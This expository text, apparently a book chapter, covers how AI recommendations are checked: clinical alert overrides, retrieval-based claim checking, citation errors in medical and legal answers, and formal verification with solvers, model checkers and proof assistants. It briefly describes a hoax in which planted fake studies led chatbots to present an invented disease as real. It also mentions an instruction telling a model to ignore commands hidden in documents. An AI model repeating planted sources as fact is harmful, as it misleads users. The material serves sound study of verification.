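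Hospitals have a reason to switch alerts off because prescribers override most of them, dismissing the warning and continuing with the order. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and put the override rate for warnings about drug combinations at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

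Overriding an alert can be right or wrong, so these rates do not show how many alerts were wrong. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study in which clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. Almost all the overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of kidney and age alerts were not. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) found that prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 kidney alerts. Reviewers judged 29% of a sample of these overrides appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily.

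Ignoring a correct kidney alert can harm patients. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, cites one study that found 30.8 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides of kidney alerts, and none after appropriate overrides.

Clinicians can work well with alerts when most of the alerts are right. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a language model checked 213 past prescriptions against package insert text looked up by drug code. It flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions and 15 acceptable ones. Two junior pharmacists then reviewed the 77 alerts. They correctly overrode ten of the 15 false alarms, accepted the other five, and wrongly overrode one valid alert.

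These conditions were favourable, since 29% of the prescriptions were faulty. If only 5% had been faulty, about two thirds of the alerts would have been false at the same error rates. The system also had no access to kidney function data, so it could not have applied the 400 mg cap.

### The study behind the rule

Some rules can be checked without predicting outcomes. Applying the 400 mg cap takes only two comparisons, and many permissions do not depend on a forecast either. For example, the rule that patients may see only their own records expresses a decision about rights. Checking preconditions does require a model of outcomes, though it can be very small. The robot checker has to predict that opening a fridge leaves it open, and it assumes that every action succeeds.

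A dose cap also depends on a model of outcomes, the one experts used to set the limit. Reducing their work to a number makes the cap easy to apply and audit. However, a program cannot determine from "400 mg" which patients the experts had evidence about or whether later research has changed the conclusion.

Such a limit can become outdated, as happened with metformin, a common diabetes drug. The 2014 study of kidney alerts used a metformin threshold of 50 mL/min in creatinine clearance, another estimate of kidney function. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration revised its advice after reviewing the published studies. The label now rules the drug out only below an eGFR of 30, but advises against starting it between 30 and 45. A verifier that still used the older threshold would reject some treatment that the label allows. An outdated rule can also lead a verifier to accept doses that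 it should reject, if research has since revealed a new danger.

Somebody has to keep the rules current. In the system that Liu and colleagues tested, updating a drug means editing one database record, but the 583 entries still take staff time to maintain. Zhu and colleagues store the exact source passage with every entry, so a reviewer can trace a limit to its source document but must still check whether that document is out of date.

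## Checking claims against retrieved sources

Many recommendations contain statements that nobody has turned into a rule. A language model may write that a drug needs no adjustment in kidney disease, or that a court has already decided a point of law. If a trusted document covers the matter, a verifier can find the passage and compare. This is a *retrieval check*, and it has four steps:

1. Split the recommendation into separate claims.
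2. Search a collection of documents for the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. Decide whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.
4. Combine the verdicts into one for the whole recommendation.

Suppose the model justifies its 1,000 mg recommendation with the sentence "The usual adult dose is 1,000 mg a day, and kidney disease does not change it." The two claims in this sentence need separate verdicts. If the label gives 1,000 mg as the usual dose, it supports the first claim, but its 400 mg cap for patients with kidney disease contradicts the second.

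The third step depends on *entailment*. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. The cap entails that 1,000 mg exceeds the permitted dose for a patient with an eGFR of 25, but not that 400 mg is the best dose for that patient. In practice the standard is looser. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts a claim as supported if a human reviewer would agree that it is true, given the source. A language model usually makes this judgement, so the result is not guaranteed to be correct.

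SourceCheckup, the system that Wu and colleagues built, compares every claim in an answer with every source the answer cites. Let e(c, s) be 1 if source s supports claim c, and 0 if it does not. Then

claim c is supported if maxₛ e(c, s) = 1

the answer is fully supported if min꜀ maxₛ e(c, s) = 1

Each claim therefore needs at least one supporting source, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail the answer.

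Each step can go wrong:

- **Splitting:** A claim can lose its condition. One answer gave the share of people with a certain genetic profile who develop iron overload disease as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women. If the split drops "for men", a correct figure becomes a false claim about everyone.
- **Retrieval:** The search can miss the deciding passage. Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIMGATE*, describe a checker that judged a claim about alcohol testing of Texas drivers by a federal case, because the search had not returned the Texas statute.
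- **Judging:** The same checker accepted the claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30, while quoting a rule that sets it at 15.
- **Combining:** If an old label allowed 1,000 mg and the current one does not, a method that asks for one supporting source accepts the dose and ignores the contradiction.

### Four questions about a citation

The table separates four questions about a citation, because a citation can pass one check and fail another. The first three examples come from court filings described in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), and the last comes from *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026).

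| Question | How to test it | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in a database | A litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case |
| Is the quotation accurate? | Search the source for the exact words | A plaintiff quoted a sentence that does not appear in *Chambers v. NASCO* |
| Does the source support the claim? | Judge entailment | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a requirement in defamation cases that the opinion does not discuss |
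| Is the claim true of this case? | Compare the source's conditions and exceptions with the facts | Someone who lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs is told to appeal within 30 days, but has 60 |

In the appeal example, the 30-day rule applies to ordinary federal civil cases, but a neighbouring provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. In a case involving an agency, an answer could quote the 30-day rule word for word, and someone who read it on day 40 might abandon an appeal that was still open. The 1,000 mg recommendation has the same defect if it cites the label's usual adult dose, which is genuine but does not apply to a patient with an eGFR of 25.

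Taranukhin and Shwartz treat this as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, the authority a cited for it, and the context k, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. A verifier that receives only the claim and the passage cannot test this relation. Their pilot scored 18 answers that they wrote themselves, so it does not measure how often deployed systems fail in this way.

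Ordinary software can check whether a quotation is accurate and, with a complete database, whether a cited source exists. ABDA-NL, a tool for exploring the arguments in a dispute, makes both checks before the user sees an answer (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, *ABDA-NL*, 2026). In one built-in case, a lawsuit over who owned a baseball, a language model answers questions from a small set of documents, quoting them verbatim and naming the file. The server then looks up every citation in the collection and compares every quotation with the exact passages it gave the model. If any check fails, the model gets one more attempt, with an explanation of what was wrong. If the second attempt also fails, the user sees a short notice instead of an answer.

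The instructions also tell the model to ignore commands hidden in documents, and the quotation check works even if the model follows those commands. But the check cannot determine whether a genuine quotation supports the sentence next to it.

The gap between quoting a source accurately and supporting an answer with it can be large. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 on the abstracts of 200 cancer trials. The models had to state whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease or both, and copy out a supporting quotation. Depending on the model, the quotation was exact in 83% to 91% of runs. When a model offered evidence, another language model judged that the evidence supported the answer in only 48% to 79% of cases.

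### CLAIMGATE and the "not covered" verdict

CLAIMGATE checks claims that people make aloud during traffic stops, such as claims about when police may search a car. It transcribes the conversation on a local computer, and a filter picks out passages with checkable claims. A search then returns five rules from a collection of 5,742 subsections of the official 2026 statutes of Florida and Texas, plus 22 summaries of federal court rulings.

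A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fills in four fields in order. It restates the claim as a plain rule, selects one of the five retrieved rules or "none", quotes the deciding words, and marks the claim and the rule as "same", "different" or "unrelated". Code converts the last field into "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered".

The model cannot invent a citation, because the rule field accepts only the five retrieved rules or "none". "Not covered" means that the retrieved rules do not settle the claim, which may still be true or false. It is the default when the search finds nothing relevant, the model selects no rule, or the code cannot read the model's output.

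Forcha and colleagues tested the system on 141 claims held out from development. The rules supported 66 of these, contradicted 59 and did not settle 16. CLAIMGATE accepted 58 of the 66 supported claims and four of the 59 contradicted ones, which gives a true-accept rate of 88% and a false-accept rate of 7%. Of the other 55 contradicted claims, it rejected 39 and returned "not covered" for 16. It also returned "not covered" for all 16 claims that the rules did not settle.

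The table compares this version with four variants. Coverage is the share of claims that received a definite verdict. A serious error is a supported claim marked as contradicted, or a contradicted claim marked as supported.

| Version | Coverage | Accuracy | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIMGATE | 72% | 80.1% | 5 |
| Model gives the verdict directly | 77% | 78.7% | 13 |
| Ten retrieved rules instead of five | 82% | 85.1% | 10 |
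| Larger model (14 billion parameters) | 82% | 83.0% | 13 |
| No retrieval | 68% | 59.6% | 20 |

The versions with ten rules and with a larger model were right more often, but they also made more serious errors, because they gave definite verdicts on claims that CLAIMGATE left open. With so few claims, those two increases could be due to chance, but the increases from giving the verdict directly and from removing retrieval are statistically clearer. When the model gave its verdict directly, most of the serious errors were true claims called false, usually because the claim contained a word such as "can't" or "only". Restating the claim and quoting the rule reduced the task to comparing two plain sentences.

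The system may perform worse at a real roadside than in these tests. Forcha and colleagues wrote the test claims themselves because they had no labelled recordings of real stops, and they acknowledge that such claims are cleaner than real speech and may miss the same cases the system does. In live sessions, transcription errors such as "drink white driving" caused more problems than the verifier did. On 148 claims about allergies, also written by the team, the same verifier was 87.8% accurate and made five serious errors, compared with 20 without retrieval.

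A model given an explicit option to abstain may not use it. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions. In each excerpt the court cited a case, and the model had to choose the holding, or ruling on a point of law, that the case was cited for. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer. Six text-generating models, with reasoning set to a minimum, still picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of these items.

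Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, picked a wrong holding on 30% of the items that did not contain the correct one. It abstained on 26% of the items that did contain the correct holding, whereas each text-generating model abstained on fewer than 8%. Gemini's wrong citations fell by half when its answer was accepted only if a model of Jev's type agreed.

### Citations in medical answers

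In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), Wu and colleagues used SourceCheckup to test seven language models on 800 medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of claims and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. With GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of claims were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. The verdicts also contain errors. In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4 judged whether sources supported claims and agreed with the majority of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs.

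A more basic problem with answers produced without retrieval is that their references may not exist. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* checked 162 references from a GPT-4 chat tool and could confirm the existence of only 60.

GPT-5 did not do much better than the older GPT-4o in a test by Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*. They asked both models the same 40 medical questions and requested citations in several formats. In the five standard reference styles, 45% to 83% of citations matched a real article. Of those matched citations, 43% to 56% of GPT-4o's and 45% to 53% of GPT-5's did not support the claim. A small model trained for this task judged support from titles and abstracts alone, so it would have missed any support that appeared only in an article's full text.

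Documents written by experts contain such errors too. Jin and colleagues applied the same verifier to about 57,000 cited statements from 6,152 clinical guideline articles, and it flagged about 5% as contradicted by the source they cited. Two reviewers examined 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed 32 as errors. Just over half of the confirmed errors concerned whether a treatment works. A recommendation that quotes a guideline correctly can therefore repeat the guideline's mistake about the original study.

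*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a retrieval check can find and repair wrong claims. GPT-4o split each answer into claims (a median of seven per answer), compared each claim with seven newly retrieved guideline passages, and rewrote any claim it judged false, for up to three rounds. Medical experts rated the results on 215 questions.

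The check caught 78% of false claims on the questions the team used to design it, but only 46% to 52% on the other three sets. It almost never rejected a true claim on those sets. The repairs helped most on 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment, because the original answers contained more inaccurate claims. Half of the answers to these cases improved and 7.5% became worse.

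### Citations in legal work

Commercial legal research tools retrieve real cases and statutes before they answer, and their makers have advertised some of them as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements). Demir cites a preregistered evaluation in which these tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In related research, general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of queries.

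A public tracker cited by Demir lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support, an error that a search for the case name would not reveal. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, and sanctioned two of them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who uncovered his false citations.

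Newer models still produce false case citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked over 8,000 case citations. The share that matched no real case, or paired a case name with another case's reference, fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.6% for GPT-5.1. These figures exclude real cases cited for something they do not support, so the total error rate is at least this high.

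They also tested whether language models with search tools can find such errors. Their benchmark has 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real appeal briefs into which they inserted mistakes, and they used 390 for the test. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 detected 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because many free copies of court opinions lack page numbers.

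Gaps in a database can make even the existence check unreliable. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that returned no result in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often searched other sources before deciding. A verifier that treats "not found" as "does not exist" will reject correct citations to obscure cases, and people who cannot afford a commercial database have no easy way to fix the error.

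### Outdated, retracted and planted sources

A source can exist, contain the quoted words and entail the claim, and still be wrong. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, showed this with an invented skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes. Her team published two blog posts and two fake studies about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. Futurism reports that Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real within weeks. Three researchers then cited the fake studies in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Their paper was retracted after the hoax was exposed, according to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026).

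A retrieval check that accepted any web page would have confirmed claims about bixonimania. *Provenance checks* also cover who published a passage, when, and in which version, whether anyone has retracted it, and whether the stored copy has changed. A requirement for peer review would have excluded the blog posts and the fake studies but not the *Cureus* paper. The verifier could have excluded that paper by looking up retractions, but only after the journal had retracted it.

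Law has a similar problem with decisions that later courts have overruled. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note that CourtListener does not record whether a decision is still good law. A verifier that used only CourtListener could therefore confirm a citation to an overruled case, complete with an accurate quotation.

Restricting the search to a vetted collection avoids many of these problems. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the models did poorly even with web search, but better when they received selected evidence. Provenance records can also improve the search. In development tests, CLAIMGATE found the right rule among its top five results for 92.5% of claims when it searched only federal law and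 the law of the state where the stop took place, compared with 79.1% without that filter.

A vetted collection still needs updating. In the allergy test, the model without retrieval called some true statements false because it did not account for a 2023 change in US guidance on flu vaccination for people with egg allergy. Retrieval helped because the collection held the current guidance. A collection assembled in 2022 could have led the model to make the same mistakes and cite genuine official guidance for them.

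## Formal verification and the translation from words to logic

In a retrieval check, a language model usually decides whether a passage supports a claim, and it can be wrong. *Formal verification* replaces that judgement with a proof. It requires the requirement and the recommendation to be written in a formal language, where each statement has exactly one meaning. A program then either proves that the requirement holds in every case the formal version covers, or finds a case where the requirement fails.

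A formal proof applies only to the formal version of a recommendation. A computer program is already written in a formal language, but advice in ordinary words must first be translated into logic, and that translation is now the weakest step.

### Constraint solving

The rule check in the drug example tested one dose for one patient. Suppose the hospital instead asks the language model for a dosing formula for all patients, and the model recommends 20 mg a day for each point of eGFR, up to 1,000 mg. The label allows at most 400 mg when eGFR is below 30. A pharmacist might try the formula on eGFRs of 10, 20 and 30, which gives 200, 400 and 600 mg. The label allows all three doses, the last because its 400 mg limit does not apply at exactly 30.

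A constraint solver looks for a violation among all possible values. Let e be the eGFR and d the daily dose. The solver searches for numbers that satisfy three conditions at once:

e < 30

d = min(20e, 1000)

d > 400

An eGFR of 25 and a dose of 500 mg satisfy all three, so the solver returns them as a counterexample, which the pharmacist can confirm by hand. If the language model lowers its formula to 13 mg per point, no values satisfy all three, because any eGFR below 30 gives a dose below 390 mg. The solver then reports that the conditions are unsatisfiable, which proves that the formula stays within the cap at every eGFR, including untested values.

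Solvers that combine logic with arithmetic in this way are called SMT solvers, for "satisfiability modulo theories". They are most useful when several rules interact. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues use the example of a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value and come in multiples of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. Tax adds 10% to whatever the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough.

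Without credits, the chatbot is right by 35 cents:

(37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = 35.75

With credits, the fee rises to 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = 38.125 dollars. Fifteen credits pay $15 of that and cost only $9, which leaves $23.125 to pay in cash:

(9 + 23.125) × 1.10 = 35.34

The visitor can get in with six cents to spare. Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, rated the chatbot's answer correct, but the solver found the combination that proves it wrong.

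Once the formulas are written, a solver checks them automatically, and its result covers every combination of values the formulas allow. But computing time can grow steeply as more conditions interact. For some arithmetic on whole numbers, no procedure is certain to finish, so the solver may have to return "unknown".

### Model checking a plan

Some requirements concern the order of events. Dantas and colleagues give the example that authentication must come before data access. Suppose a language model writes this plan for a hospital's software assistant:

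1. Log in to the record system.
2. If the login fails, try once more.
3. Read the patient's laboratory results.
4. Draft the medication order.

The plan can break the rule even though the login comes first. A *model checker* explores every way the plan could unfold. Here, the first login can succeed, the second can succeed, or both can fail. If both fail, the plan still continues to step 3, and the assistant tries to read the results without having logged in. The model checker returns this run as a counterexample. Adding "if the second attempt fails, stop" to the plan removes the violation.

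Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The rule here, "no reading until authentication", uses "until". Temporal logic is the most common formal method in the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, with 13 relying on it.

A validator such as VAL follows one sequence of actions, while a model checker covers every run that its description allows, including rare ones that testing would probably miss. But the number of states it may have to explore can double with each extra yes-or-no fact, so 20 facts allow about a million states and 40 allow about a trillion. Most of the methods in the survey that check a plan before execution also need a finite workflow specified in advance. An agent that decides each step after seeing the result of the last one has no such workflow to check.

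VeriPlan, a system presented at a 2025 conference on human-computer interaction, applies model checking to plans that a language model writes for ordinary users. The users state their constraints, for example that one errand must come before another, and a model checker tests the plan against them before anyone carries it out. A 2026 planner for farm missions checks a language model's plans with SPIN, a long-established model checker.

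Model checking can also cover a language model's decisions across a whole task. A program describes a situation to the language model, records the action it chooses, works out which situations could follow, and repeats this until no new situations appear. The model checker then examines the resulting map of situations and actions. For a delivery robot, it could calculate the probability that the battery runs out on the way. Building the map takes at least one call to the language model for each situation in it. The result holds only if the language model always chooses the same action in the same situation, because a different choice could lead to situations the map leaves out.

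### Proof assistants

A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq checks mathematical proofs written by a person or a language model. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. How the writer found the proof does not matter, as with the witness for a greatest common divisor.

In Lean, the claim about the improved dosing formula looks like this:

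theorem dose_ok (e : ℝ) (h : e < 30) : min (13 * e) 1000 ≤ 400

The first bracket introduces e as any real number, and the second assumes that e is below 30. The claim follows the last colon. The proof first shows that the dose is at most 13e, because the smaller of two numbers is never more than the first. It then shows that 13e is below 390, because e is below 30.

A solver could settle this claim by itself. Proof assistants are worth the extra work for claims that automatic methods cannot settle, such as many claims about data of any length. A post on kirancodes.me discusses a file compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The post's author tested the program with many unusual inputs and found a bug that could write data past the end of the memory reserved for it. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program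 needs to run, which the proof did not cover.

Formal verification has mainly required expert labour. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose code has been proved to do exactly what its specification requires. The code is only about 8,700 lines long, but the specification took experts years.

Language models have reduced the time formal verification takes. A presentation from the Lean project (2026) describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety component of Move, a programming language for financial contracts. The 39,000-line project took 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. Claude handled routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey still had to devise the new proof strategies.

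A more famous case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, a team of AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof in a little under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens. Lean checked the proof, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem had the same statement as in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. That comparison matters because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

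### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied the same approach to ordinary software (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). They took 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

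Each fuzz test already required the library to handle any input without failing. The team turned this requirement into a formal property of the compiled program, the version that a processor executes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

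Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) notes that formal verification used to be too expensive for almost everyone. Anthropic's work took a few weeks. The proofs are long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody needs to read the proofs, because the kernel checks them.

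A proof attempt fails if the property is false, so the work also exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included logic errors and memory errors, one of which caused a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat on certain inputs. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to its published standard, which is a much stronger property than not crashing.

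The guarantees apply only to the 239 entry points and to inputs below the size limit. The formal model assumes a single-threaded program running on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. It leaves out errors caused by several threads running at once, by code loaded while the program runs, or by hardware faults. A library that returns a wrong result without crashing still satisfies the property, unless an assertion in the test would catch the mistake. Attempts to prove the property failed for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those as well.

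Proofs have therefore become easy to produce for code. The program was its own formal description, programmers had written the fuzz tests years earlier, and "the program does not crash" needs little interpretation. A hospital's prescribing policy and a chatbot's answer about it are not written in a precise form, so both need more interpretation before they can be checked.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

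Amazon sells a service that tries to bring this kind of proof to answers in ordinary language. It checks whether a chatbot's answer follows from a written policy, such as an airline's refund conditions. An and colleagues describe how it works:

1. **Translate the policy.** Software splits the document into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables, such as "the passenger travelled", and logical rules that connect them. The software then merges variables that mean the same thing.
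2. **Vet the translation.** An expert can read the rules in simple "if … then …" sentences, correct them, and try them on sample questions. Automatic checks point out contradictory rules and unused variables, and a solver generates further test cases.
3. **Translate the answer.** Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion.
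4. **Compare the translations.** A solver tests whether the three translations are logically equivalent, even if they look different. By default all three must agree. If they do not, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous.
5. **Test the answer.** The solver compares the agreed translation with the policy.

Let M be the rules of the policy, P the premises and C the conclusion. The last step gives one of four results:

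| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Impossible | P contradicts M |
| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false |
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
| Satisfiable | M and P leave open whether C is true |

An answer is accepted only if it is "valid". The chatbot's answer about the park is "satisfiable", because the senior can get in with credits but not without them. The service returns one scenario of each kind to show what the answer left out. On policies from six businesses, 9% of answers passed initially, and 46% passed after a language model revised them using this feedback for up to three rounds.

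The comparison in step 4 removes some translation errors, but not those that all three models share. The three calls also add 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average. Vetting is a larger burden for long documents. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

### What "99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues report soundness above 99%. They tested the service on questions about 59 documents from a public dataset, each with an answer that holds only under stated conditions. To create wrong answers, they removed a condition, reversed the claim or merged contradictory conditions. The test set had 377 correct examples and 186 others, including 14 questions that the documents could not answer. They used translated policies that nobody had vetted and ran each example three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

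The table compares the service with a version that translates each answer only once, and with language models that directly judge whether the answer is right.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted (of 1,131) | Other answers accepted (of 558) | "Soundness" | Share of accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 99.4% | 94.4% |
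| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Language model judge, three verdicts that agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 (5.4%) | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| Language model judge, one verdict after extended reasoning | 622 (55.0%) | 49 (8.8%) | 97.1% | 92.7% |

The service accepted ten wrong answers, so it is not sound in the strict sense. An and colleagues use the word for a rate:

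"soundness" = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A service that rejected everything would score 100% on this measure. An and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the share of correct answers accepted. They chose the measure because their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any one request is to receive a wrong approval.

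About one in 18 of the answers the service approved was wrong, which is the figure someone needs when they have just received an approved answer. By that measure, the service did only slightly better than a language model judge with extended reasoning, which accepted nearly four times as many correct answers. The service has a clearer advantage in its false-accept rate, which was 1.8%, about a fifth of that judge's. The service also shows which rules led to a verdict, so a person can trace a mistake.

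Vetting improved the results in a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy. With the unvetted translation, the service accepted 11 of 44 correct statements and two of 18 incorrect ones. After several hours of expert vetting, it accepted 20 of the correct statements and none of the incorrect ones. About a third of the test statements were not used in the vetting. Eighteen incorrect statements are too few to establish that the rate of accepting them is near zero, because a verifier that accepts 15% of incorrect statements would still reject all 18 about one time in 20.

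Both tests may also be easier than real use. An and colleagues point out that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make, and that tables of numbers, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to translate into logic without an expert.

### Why other translation figures are so much lower

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for checking the plans of language model agents. They cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Many of the others were grammatically correct, so software would have accepted them.

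This is consistent with Amazon's 99.4%, because the planning benchmark scores translations while Amazon scores final decisions. A translation with the wrong meaning always lowers the benchmark score, but it lowers Amazon's figure only if it leads to a wrong approval. Suppose a system translates only 300 of 1,000 answers correctly. If its safeguards prevent a wrong approval for all but ten of the other 700, it still scores at least 99% on Amazon's measure.

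The tasks also differ. Amazon's models translate a short answer into variables that already exist, and they can decline. In Amazon's test, the service did not accept 85% of the correct answers. The effect of bad translations appears mainly there, although gaps in the translated policies also contributed.

The survey's authors say its evidence is thin. They searched six databases in May 2026 for studies from 2022 onwards and excluded work on chatbots that do not plan, so a check like Amazon's falls outside the survey's scope. One reviewer chose the 38 studies. Three authors screened the results of a repeated search in September and mostly agreed with one another, but they found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

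The survey rates its evidence with GRADE, a system from medicine that assesses how much further research is likely to change a finding. Of the nine main claims, two are rated Moderate and seven Very Low, the lowest rating. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow area. One of the survey's findings is that blocking unsafe actions does not reliably lead to safe completion of the task.

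### A valid proof of a bad answer

An invented prescribing policy shows how a translation error can pass through a correct proof. The policy reads: "Patients with an eGFR of 30 or more may receive up to 1,000 mg a day, except that patients who take a medicine that slows the drug's removal may receive at most 400 mg." A language model translates it into one rule and drops the exception:

if eGFR ≥ 30, any dose up to 1,000 mg is permitted

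A patient with an eGFR of 45 takes such a medicine, and the proposer recommends 1,000 mg a day. The solver then proves that the dose is permitted:

1. The patient's eGFR is 45.
2. Since 45 ≥ 30, the rule permits any dose up to 1,000 mg.
3. The recommended dose is 1,000 mg, so the rule permits it.

Every step is correct, but the dose is two and a half times what the policy allows for this patient. If the rule had included the exception, the solver would have returned "invalid". Translating the answer three times would not help, because the solver would check all three translations against the same faulty rule.

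An and colleagues found the same kind of error in their translation of Ryanair's policy, where it blocked a correct answer. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later makes exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to let board. The translation included both rules but did not connect them. When a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been refused boarding that a refund was due, the service returned "impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules. The expert could see the mistake because the rules contradicted each other, whereas the dosing example produces no warning because it contains no conflict.

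A mistranslation can also make a false claim provable by changing what kind of thing a variable stands for. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that provides formal verification, describe an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. Researchers gave a translation model a deliberately false statement: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an assumption that can never be true, so the false claim became provable. The researchers found silent changes like this in every specially trained translation model they tested, most often in the models that were best at translating correct statements.

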